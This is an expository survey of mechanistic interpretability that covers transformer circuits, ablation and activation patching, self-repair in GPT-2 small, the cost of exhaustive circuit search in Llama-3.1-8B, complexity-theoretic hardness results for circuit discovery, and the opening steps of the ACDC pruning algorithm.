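# The scaling limits of mechanistic interpretability: search cost and the need for predictive theory

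## What mechanistic interpretability looks for and how it tests a part

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the computations inside neural networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as translating those computations into algorithms that people can understand. An automatic training process sets a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it runs on. Nobody writes down the steps that the trained network carries out, so researchers have to recover them afterwards, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. One motive is safety, since developers and users keep discovering abilities in a model, some of them harmful, long after training ends.

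Mechanistic interpretability is hard to scale because the parts of a network act together, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. Researchers can test every combination in a very small network, but not in a language model with billions of weights.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Every token position has its own stream, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore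 the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much it takes from each earlier position, and adds a transformed version of what it reads to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the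 next token.

A forward pass is one complete run from text to logits, and researchers usually measure an experiment's compute in forward passes. The numbers a part produces during the run are its activations. Every part adds its output to a shared stream, so that output can reach any later layer directly, and information can always bypass the part a researcher is studying.

### Components, features and circuits

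A component is any internal part of a network that a researcher can test on its own. For example, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of that model's 144 attention heads. The number of components in a model depends on how finely the researcher divides it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with roughly two to four billion weights. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers combined, but between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons.

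A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classification network. Each detector is a neuron that responds to curved lines in one orientation, and together the detectors cover every orientation. The evidence for this reading is unusually thorough. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next one started. When they set weights by hand to detect curves, the resulting neurons closely mimicked the originals.

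A feature can span several neurons. Researchers often assume that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of neurons, but they have not settled on a definition of the word. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, so it leaves out anything a network learns before scientists do. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

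A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a given behaviour. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The window and wheel detectors in earlier layers, the car neuron and the weights between them form a circuit. In language models, the components are often whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than single neurons.

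Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature, and this makes circuits harder to read. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

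Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that the two concepts are separate. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. For instance, InceptionV1 has no dedicated car neuron in the layer after its car detector. It spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two do not appear together.

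This is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, n, even though only n directions can be at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network stored only the two most important. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, because activating one looks like slightly activating its neighbours. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results would generalise to real networks.

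If superposition is common, switching off one neuron may disturb several features and remove none of them completely. Some researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features before testing them.

### Testing one component

A test starts with a behaviour and a number that measures it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a simple grammatical task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from templates. At that difference, the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

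The researcher runs the model on a sentence and records the logit difference, then reruns it on the same sentence but overwrites the output of one component, say head 9.9, before it enters the stream. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream. The change in the logit difference between the two runs is that component's effect. Testing all 144 heads this way takes 144 forward passes per sentence, plus the original run.

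Ablation means replacing a component's output, for instance with zero or with its average, to remove the component's influence. Activation patching means replacing it with the component's output on a different input. The terms overlap in practice, and some authors treat patching as a form of ablation.

The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on the usual level of an output, so a zero can break computations unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that zeros typically push a network outside the range of activations it had in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts a model down to the parts that one task needs,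 reports that zero ablation requires keeping more components than mean ablation does. However, Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with averages.

An average also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Every sentence in the Mary and John task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that some name occurs twice. To remove that information, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

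Patching only detects components whose output differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden. Patching between them will find components that distinguish the two people but miss those that detect a political leader, since these do the same thing on both prompts. Suppose such a component adds 2 to the measure on both prompts. Patching it changes nothing, while setting it to zero lowers the measure by 2. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified single-block model that the effect of patching depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on the component's level on one of them, and that neither effect limits the other without further assumptions.

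Patching can also run in two directions. Noising inserts an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original, to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising inserts an original activation into a run on the altered prompt, to see what restores it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small. Restoring head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting head 9.9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, and the head ranked twelfth on that measure. How well the two rankings agree depends on the altered prompt. When that prompt only swapped the two names, the rank correlation was 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

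*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when testing a circuit: how finely to divide the model, which type of component to alter, what value to insert, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Earlier studies used many different combinations, so two published scores for the same circuit may not be comparable.

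### When components interact

Head 9.9 looks weak under noising partly because the rest of the model still runs on the original prompt, where other heads also promote the right name. In the simplest case, either of two heads, A and B, can supply the answer, and the logit difference is 3 as long as one of them works. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both destroys the behaviour.

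An interaction is an effect of several components together that is not the sum of their separate effects. For two components:

interaction(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

The table sets the backup case beside its opposite, in which the behaviour needs both heads at once.

| Heads removed | Logit difference if either head suffices | Logit difference if both are needed |
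|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 |

The definition extends to three or more components by taking the effect of removing the whole group and subtracting everything its smaller subgroups already account for.

Real models contain both patterns. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads, including head 9.9, copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues removed all three together, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, had compensated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment under somewhat different conditions. Removing the three heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name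 movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any score that examines components one at a time in the intact model.

The negative pattern appears earlier in the same circuit. One group of heads detects that a name has occurred twice, and a later group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this to steer the name movers away from that name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs between the two groups and found a negative interaction in every one. Some of their results don't fit the backup explanation well, though. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement.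 Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages and measured each head's direct influence on the output, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activations from a second prompt and measured the total effect.

This compensation, called self-repair, occurs in more than one task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it in many heads in the later layers of several models. The repair was imperfect, so ablation usually still left a small but noticeable loss. A single-head test may therefore detect a head that has backups, but will understate its importance.

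### Faithfulness and minimality

A candidate circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on a specified set of inputs. Researchers usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and running what remains. Wang and colleagues tested a circuit of 26 attention heads this way, leaving the MLP layers intact. The circuit reached a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

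Such a test removes many components at once, so interactions between them affect the score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is removed.

A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. In the two-head example, a circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly but doesn't show that B exists. Wang and colleagues found this problem in a smaller circuit that omitted the backup heads and still came within 0.1 of the full model. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and checks that both respond alike. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and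 whole functional groups revealed no serious mismatch, but a search that built up the worst subset one head at a time found mismatches of up to 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour itself.

Minimality is the requirement that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts. Tests for it vary in strictness. In the two-head example, a strict test would reject a circuit made of A and B, because either head can be removed if the other stays. Wang and colleagues used a more lenient test, which keeps a head if removing it matters once some other set of heads is gone. A and B would both pass that test. All 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed it, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

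Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing a whole group of heads whose function they already understood. Without such prior knowledge, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the only methods guaranteed to account for interactions require a full combinatorial search, which is intractable for current models. In their own study, Wang and colleagues still could not explain what produces the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads or what the MLP layers contribute. It is unclear whether researchers can find the combinations that matter with a feasible amount of computation, or whether a complete list of them would amount to an explanation.

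## How large the search is and what complexity theory proves about it

Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta with eight billion weights, is small by current standards but far too large to test exhaustively. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP of 14,336 neurons. That makes 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in total.

### What it would cost to test every combination

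A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, uses the same factor of two to count Llama 3's operations. For a model with 8 billion weights, a 100-token prompt therefore takes about 2 × 8 billion × 100, or 1.6 × 10¹², operations.

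Training takes about six operations per weight per token, because it must also compute how to adjust every weight. This rule closely matches published figures. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion training tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the number Meta reports. For GPT-3 it gives 3.15 × 10²³, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. Meta trained the 8B Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

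The table shows what it would cost to ablate every combination of a given kind once, on a single 100-token prompt.

| Components ablated together | Number of combinations | Operations | Compared with training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 523,776 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | About a millionth |
| Three heads | 178 million | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% |
| Two neurons | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10²³ | About a quarter |
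| Three neurons | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 36,000 times |
| Any set of heads | 2¹⁰²⁴, or 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2.9 × 10³²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁹⁶ times |

During training, each of Meta's GPUs sustained about 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one GPU would take 35 minutes to test the pairs of heads and eight days to test the triples. It would take 13 years to test the pairs of neurons and two million years to test the triples.

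Layers below the earliest ablated neuron compute exactly what they did in the original run, so a researcher can reuse their results, which cuts the computation for pairs by about a third. But one prompt is not enough to characterise a behaviour. With 1,000 prompts, testing every pair of neurons would take about 230 times as much computation as training the model. Each behaviour needs its own prompts, so testing a hundred behaviours would take about 23,000 times as much computation as training.

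Better hardware could make it feasible to test pairs of neurons, but not arbitrary sets. The compute used to train the model is enough for about 4.5 × 10¹¹ forward passes on 100-token prompts, which would test every subset of 38 heads. Each additional head doubles the number of subsets, so a computer a billion times faster could test every subset of only 68 of the 1,024 heads.

Limiting the size of the circuit still leaves a very large number of candidates. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, and GPT-2 small contains about 3 × 10²⁸ different sets of that many heads. Llama-3.1-8B contains about 3 × 10⁵¹.

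### Why a huge number of candidates is not proof of difficulty

A search can have an astronomical number of candidates and still be easy. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to order 1,000 names, but a computer can sort them alphabetically with about 10,000 comparisons, because each comparison rules out a large share of the remaining orders. A clever method might narrow the search for circuits in a similar way. Showing that no such method exists requires an argument about all possible algorithms, which is the kind of argument computational complexity theory provides.

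Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as the dividing line between feasible and infeasible, since an exponential function such as 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

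NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. One example is deciding, from a list of people and which pairs know each other, whether some group of 20 all know one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by going through its 190 pairs, but nobody has found a fast way to find such a group in every list. This is the clique problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

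Researchers prove that a new problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the known one too.

### Finding a small sufficient circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this method to the questions that interpretability researchers ask about circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which have layers of neurons but no attention, and counted each neuron as one component. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are set to zero.

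The basic problem is to decide, given a network, one input and a maximum size, whether a sufficient circuit of at most that size exists. Checking a candidate takes one run of the circuit and one of the network, so the problem is in NP. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete.

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) gives a short version of the proof, which turns the clique problem into a neural network. Suppose we want to know whether a list of people includes four who all know one another. The network has an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. The input neuron switches on every person's neuron. A pair's neuron switches on only if both people's neurons are on. The output neuron switches on only if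 at least six pair neurons are on, because four people form six pairs.

A sufficient circuit of at most 12 neurons in this network must contain the input, the output, at least six pair neurons and the neuron of everyone in those pairs. This leaves room for only four people, and four people can account for six pairs only if they all know one another. Such a circuit therefore exists exactly when the network includes four people who all know one another. The same construction works for groups of any size, so a fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would also give a fast method for finding cliques.

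### A few inputs or every input

A circuit can be faithful on the inputs a researcher tried and fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on every possible input. Faithfulness tests on language models are local. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

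Finding a small global circuit is Σp2-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it strictly harder than NP-complete problems. Σp2 problems ask whether some choice works in every case, and here the question is whether some small circuit matches the network on every input. Even checking one candidate is difficult, since a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of input values. A device that instantly answered any NP question could check each candidate, but a researcher would still have to search for the right one.

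Because the local problem is NP-complete, a researcher can translate it efficiently into a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. These solvers can often handle large formulas, but they aren't guaranteed to. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this approach isn't available for the global problem. They also suggest that the difference in difficulty between the two problems partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset turn out to be unfaithful elsewhere. That explanation is fairly loose, because the theorem concerns how hard it is to find circuits and doesn't predict how often a locally faithful one will fail.

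Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured a gap between local and global answers in a small digit classifier, though for parts of the input rather than parts of the network. The classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve all its predictions, but 15 were needed to preserve them on all 4.3 billion possible inputs.

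The classifier was built from decision trees, whose branches divide the inputs into boxes with a single prediction each, so Simas could determine the second number by comparing boxes instead of running billions of inputs. Without such a structure, even checking that *one* input variable is unnecessary can be coNP-complete. NP-complete problems have a quick way to confirm a yes. For coNP-complete problems, a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but there is no known quick way to confirm a yes.

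In the worst case, sampling more test inputs doesn't close the gap either. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how many labelled examples it takes to certify that a learned system computes exactly the intended function. Some functions are easy to certify, but in networks of threshold gates with at least two layers, allowing one gate more than necessary can make the number of examples exponential in the size of the input. They prove a similar result for transformers. Tolerating a limited number of mistakes still requires exponentially many examples, and tolerating a fixed percentage can leave exponentially many failures undetected. A faster algorithm would not reduce the number of examples needed.

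### Ablation, patching, necessity and counting

Besides sufficiency, Adolfi and colleagues formalised the questions behind ablation and activation patching, and found that most of them are also computationally hard.

| What the researcher wants | On known inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| A small set whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
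| A small set whose patching carries over the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Proof that no small part of a given set is indispensable | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| The number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Polynomial time | Open |

The patching problem starts with one input, whose output the researcher wants to reproduce, and a set of other inputs. The circuit's neurons keep their activations from the first input, while all other neurons take theirs from one of the other inputs. The circuit passes if the network still gives the first input's output whichever other input is used. Critics of zero ablation often recommend patching, but the table shows that changing the replacement value does not make the search easy. Clamping neurons to a chosen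 value, another common intervention, has the same classification as ablation.

A necessary circuit is a set of components that overlaps every sufficient circuit. In the earlier example where either head A or head B can supply the answer, A alone is sufficient but not necessary. The set containing both is necessary, because ablating it disables every way of producing the behaviour. Necessary circuits are therefore useful for switching off a behaviour reliably. But to confirm that a set is necessary, a researcher has to consider all the sufficient circuits in the network.

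If a network had many small sufficient circuits, even a crude search might find one, so knowing how many there are would help predict how hard the search will be. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and its hardest members are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Exact counting is therefore not a quick way to predict whether a search will be easy.

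### Small circuits, shallow networks and approximate answers

Parameterised complexity studies whether an NP-hard problem becomes manageable when everything that makes it difficult stays small, as it may in practice. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two NP-complete problems, clique and vertex cover, which can both be posed on a list of pairs of acquaintances. Vertex cover is the problem of finding k people such that every pair on the list includes at least one of them. An algorithm can solve it in a number of steps proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the list. For k = 20, 2ᵏ is about a million, and the number of steps still grows only in proportion to the size of the list.

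Nobody knows a comparable algorithm for cliques. Trying every group of 20 among 1,000 people takes about 3 × 10⁴¹ attempts, and that number grows roughly as the twentieth power of the number of people. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as the clique problem in this finer sense. Computer scientists do not expect any algorithm for such a problem to limit the rapid growth in running time to the small quantity.

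Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if the network's depth, its largest weight, its number of inputs and outputs, and the size of the requested circuit are all small at once. The acquaintance network shows why, since it has four layers however many people are on the list, and its connections have weights of only 0 or 1. The problem becomes manageable if depth and width are both small, but only because the whole network is then small.

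Minimising the number of neurons is still hard when one can build a new network instead of choosing among the neurons of an existing one. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even when the input is a single number.

Researchers rarely need the very smallest circuit, so a good approximation might do, such as a circuit guaranteed to be within ten neurons of the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding one is still NP-hard. They join copies of the network, 11 in this case, so that a solution for the whole contains a solution for each copy. If the whole solution has at most ten extra neurons, the solution for at least one copy has none. An algorithm with a guaranteed margin of ten would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem exactly.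 The same argument works for any fixed margin.

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within an arbitrarily small percentage of the minimum size. This result alone does not rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size. Assuming widely held conjectures, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm: those that are always fast but wrong in a small number of cases, those that are always fast and probably right, and those that are always right and probably fast.

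### Questions that have fast answers

Some weaker questions are easy, such as finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, meaning a neuron whose removal changes the output. The rest of the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

A binary search quickly finds a circuit with a breaking point. The researcher puts the neurons in some order and removes them one at a time, which gives a series of networks from the complete one, which gives the right output, to the empty one, which does not. The researcher tests the network halfway along the series, then continues with the smaller networks if it works and the larger ones if it fails. Each test halves the remaining range, until a working network is right next to a failing one. The working network is the circuit, and the neuron that separates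 the two is the breaking point. This takes about log₂ n tests, which is 10 for Llama-3.1-8B's heads and 19 for its neurons.

The procedure works even if removing more neurons sometimes restores the output, because any series that starts with a success and ends with a failure must contain a success immediately followed by a failure. The quality of the result depends heavily on the order in which neurons are removed. If the first neuron in the list is indispensable, every later network fails and the search returns the complete network as its circuit, which satisfies the definition but is useless. Removing the least important neurons first, for instance according to their gradients, is likely to give a smaller circuit, but this isn't guaranteed.

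Adolfi and colleagues argue that existing methods that prune one component at a time are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. This would explain why some published circuits contain unnecessary parts. No one yet knows whether a fast algorithm exists for the intermediate goal of finding a circuit, of any size, that contains no smaller sufficient circuit.

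Redundancy is easy to check in a small group of components once the researcher has chosen the group, though knowing which components to include is hard. An algorithm tries every subset to see whether the behaviour survives. The computation needed doubles with each component added to the group but grows only moderately with the size of the network. The three name movers and eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small have 2,048 subsets. A group of 20 heads has about a million, which one GPU could test in a little over an hour on a 100-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. Checking every possible input as well would be feasible only if the number of input neurons were also small.

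It is also easy to list neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, such as pictures with and without cars. The researcher runs all the inputs through the network and compares each neuron's activations with a threshold, without having to search through combinations of neurons.

### Hardness results for inputs and for brains

Barceló and colleagues had found similar obstacles to explaining a model's decisions in terms of its inputs. Suppose a model rejects a loan application based on a list of yes-or-no facts. The applicant might ask for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, or for the smallest set of facts that guarantees rejection whatever the others are. For multilayer perceptrons, the first question is NP-complete and the second is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For a single-layer linear model, both have fast algorithms. For decision trees, the first has a fast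 algorithm, but the second is NP-complete.

Barceló and colleagues found one sense in which shallow networks are easier to explain. Finding the smallest change is NP-hard even with only a few layers, so the standard complexity classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. But they also used a finer scale that tracks depth, and showed, for example, that the problem is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, given a standard conjecture and a limit on the precision of the weights. The results on circuits concern other questions, so they don't conflict with this one. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that finding a smallest set of decisive facts is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

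Neuroscientists face a version of the circuit problem in living animals, where they can switch off selected neurons and see whether a behaviour disappears. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) prove that finding a smallest sufficient set of neurons in a model of such a circuit is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and Σp2, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than both.

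The extra difficulty comes from loops in the brain, where a neuron's activity can feed back to it through other neurons. A circuit may therefore run for an exponentially long time before its output neuron fires. Sharma and Srivastava show that predicting whether the output will ever fire is PSPACE-complete, even when each neuron has at most six connections. A forward pass through a transformer has no such loops and always ends after a fixed number of layers, so checking what one circuit does on one input takes little compute.

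*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a definition of what it means to understand a neural circuit in neuroscience. It shows that, under certain assumptions, reaching that understanding is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

Researchers have more access to artificial networks than to brains because they can read every weight and change any activation. That access makes each experiment easier to run and more exact, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations to search. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij prove that finding a sufficient circuit remains intractable even with a complete wiring diagram and full freedom to observe and intervene.

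### How far the theorems apply to trained language models

All of these hardness results are about the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm succeeds on every network, and the proofs rely on networks designed to encode a difficult puzzle. Nobody would obtain the acquaintance network by training on text. An algorithm could fail on these designed networks and still work well on every model that people use. Barceló and colleagues name this as a limitation of their analysis.

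Training a neural network is the best-known example of a problem that is hard in theory but manageable in practice. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts, Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden neurons and one output neuron can fit a given set of examples. The paper also warns that this theorem does not make every practical case hard. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues prove that finding the best weights for a two-layer network is among the hardest problems in ∃R, a class that contains all of NP. Companies nevertheless train networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

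Training succeeds because nobody needs the best possible weights, and an engineer can measure directly whether the weights are good enough. A researcher who wants a reasonably small circuit that reproduces a behaviour on a test set is in a similar position. But a claim that a circuit contains every component that matters, or that no smaller circuit would reproduce the behaviour, is about all the circuits the researcher has not examined, so a good score for one circuit does not support it.

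The probabilistic results also leave open the possibility of a fast algorithm that is right about every trained model. They exclude fast algorithms that fail in only a small number of cases, but those cases are drawn from all possible networks, of which trained models are a tiny fraction. An algorithm that is right about every trained model could still be wrong about a vast number of other networks.

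The theorems also differ from laboratory practice. They concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and Adolfi and colleagues argue that they carry over to searches among individual neurons in transformers because transformers contain MLP layers. They apply less directly to circuits of whole attention heads. The proofs mostly require the circuit to give exactly the same yes-or-no output as the network, while in practice researchers accept a circuit that recovers most of the logit difference. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that yes-or-no outputs are an important source of the difficulty, but they leave approximate agreement between outputs to future work.

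Most of the hardness results also assume that P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved or disproved by December 2026. If P = NP, the NP-complete and Σp2-complete problems in the table would have polynomial-time algorithms, but these might still be too slow to use, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial.

The most serious objection is that training may produce networks with a structure that makes circuits easy to find. Redundancy is one candidate, because a simple search is more likely to find a circuit if many different circuits can produce the behaviour. However, the circuit it found would be only one of several competing explanations.

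Adolfi and colleagues accept that such structure is possible but reply that the evidence so far is against it. They point to studies in which automated searches returned circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary, or whose quality varied widely between tasks and settings. These failures could occur because the problem is hard on real models or because the search methods are poor, and none of them measures how hard the problem is on a trained network. The reply shifts the burden of proof to those who believe in helpful structure, but it doesn't show that the structure is absent.

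Knowing the tree structure of Simas's digit classifier reduced a check over 4.3 billion inputs to a comparison of boxes. But Simas stresses that finding and confirming such a structure takes additional work. In language models, only a few of the billions of potential interactions may be large, in which case a researcher might find them without testing every combination.

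## Cheaper searches by single removals, gradients and learned masks

In practice, researchers score each component or connection separately, or use gradient descent to adjust all of them together, rather than search through subsets. They then test the resulting circuit as a whole. Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons in turn takes about half an hour on one GPU for a single 100-token prompt. Gradient methods can estimate the effects of all these ablations in a fraction of a second, but the estimates are sometimes badly wrong.

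### Pruning one connection at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching experiments that earlier researchers had run by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, works on edges, where an edge is one component's contribution to another component's input. Each component receives a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can change what one head receives from another and leave all other inputs unchanged. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. It compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to set its attention pattern, then copies values from the positions it attends to. When edges into these three inputs are counted separately, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

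The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, altered prompts that do not, and a threshold. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the complete network and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the signal with its value on the altered prompt and run the network. All edges removed earlier stay removed.
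3. Measure how far the next-token probabilities are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than the threshold, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.

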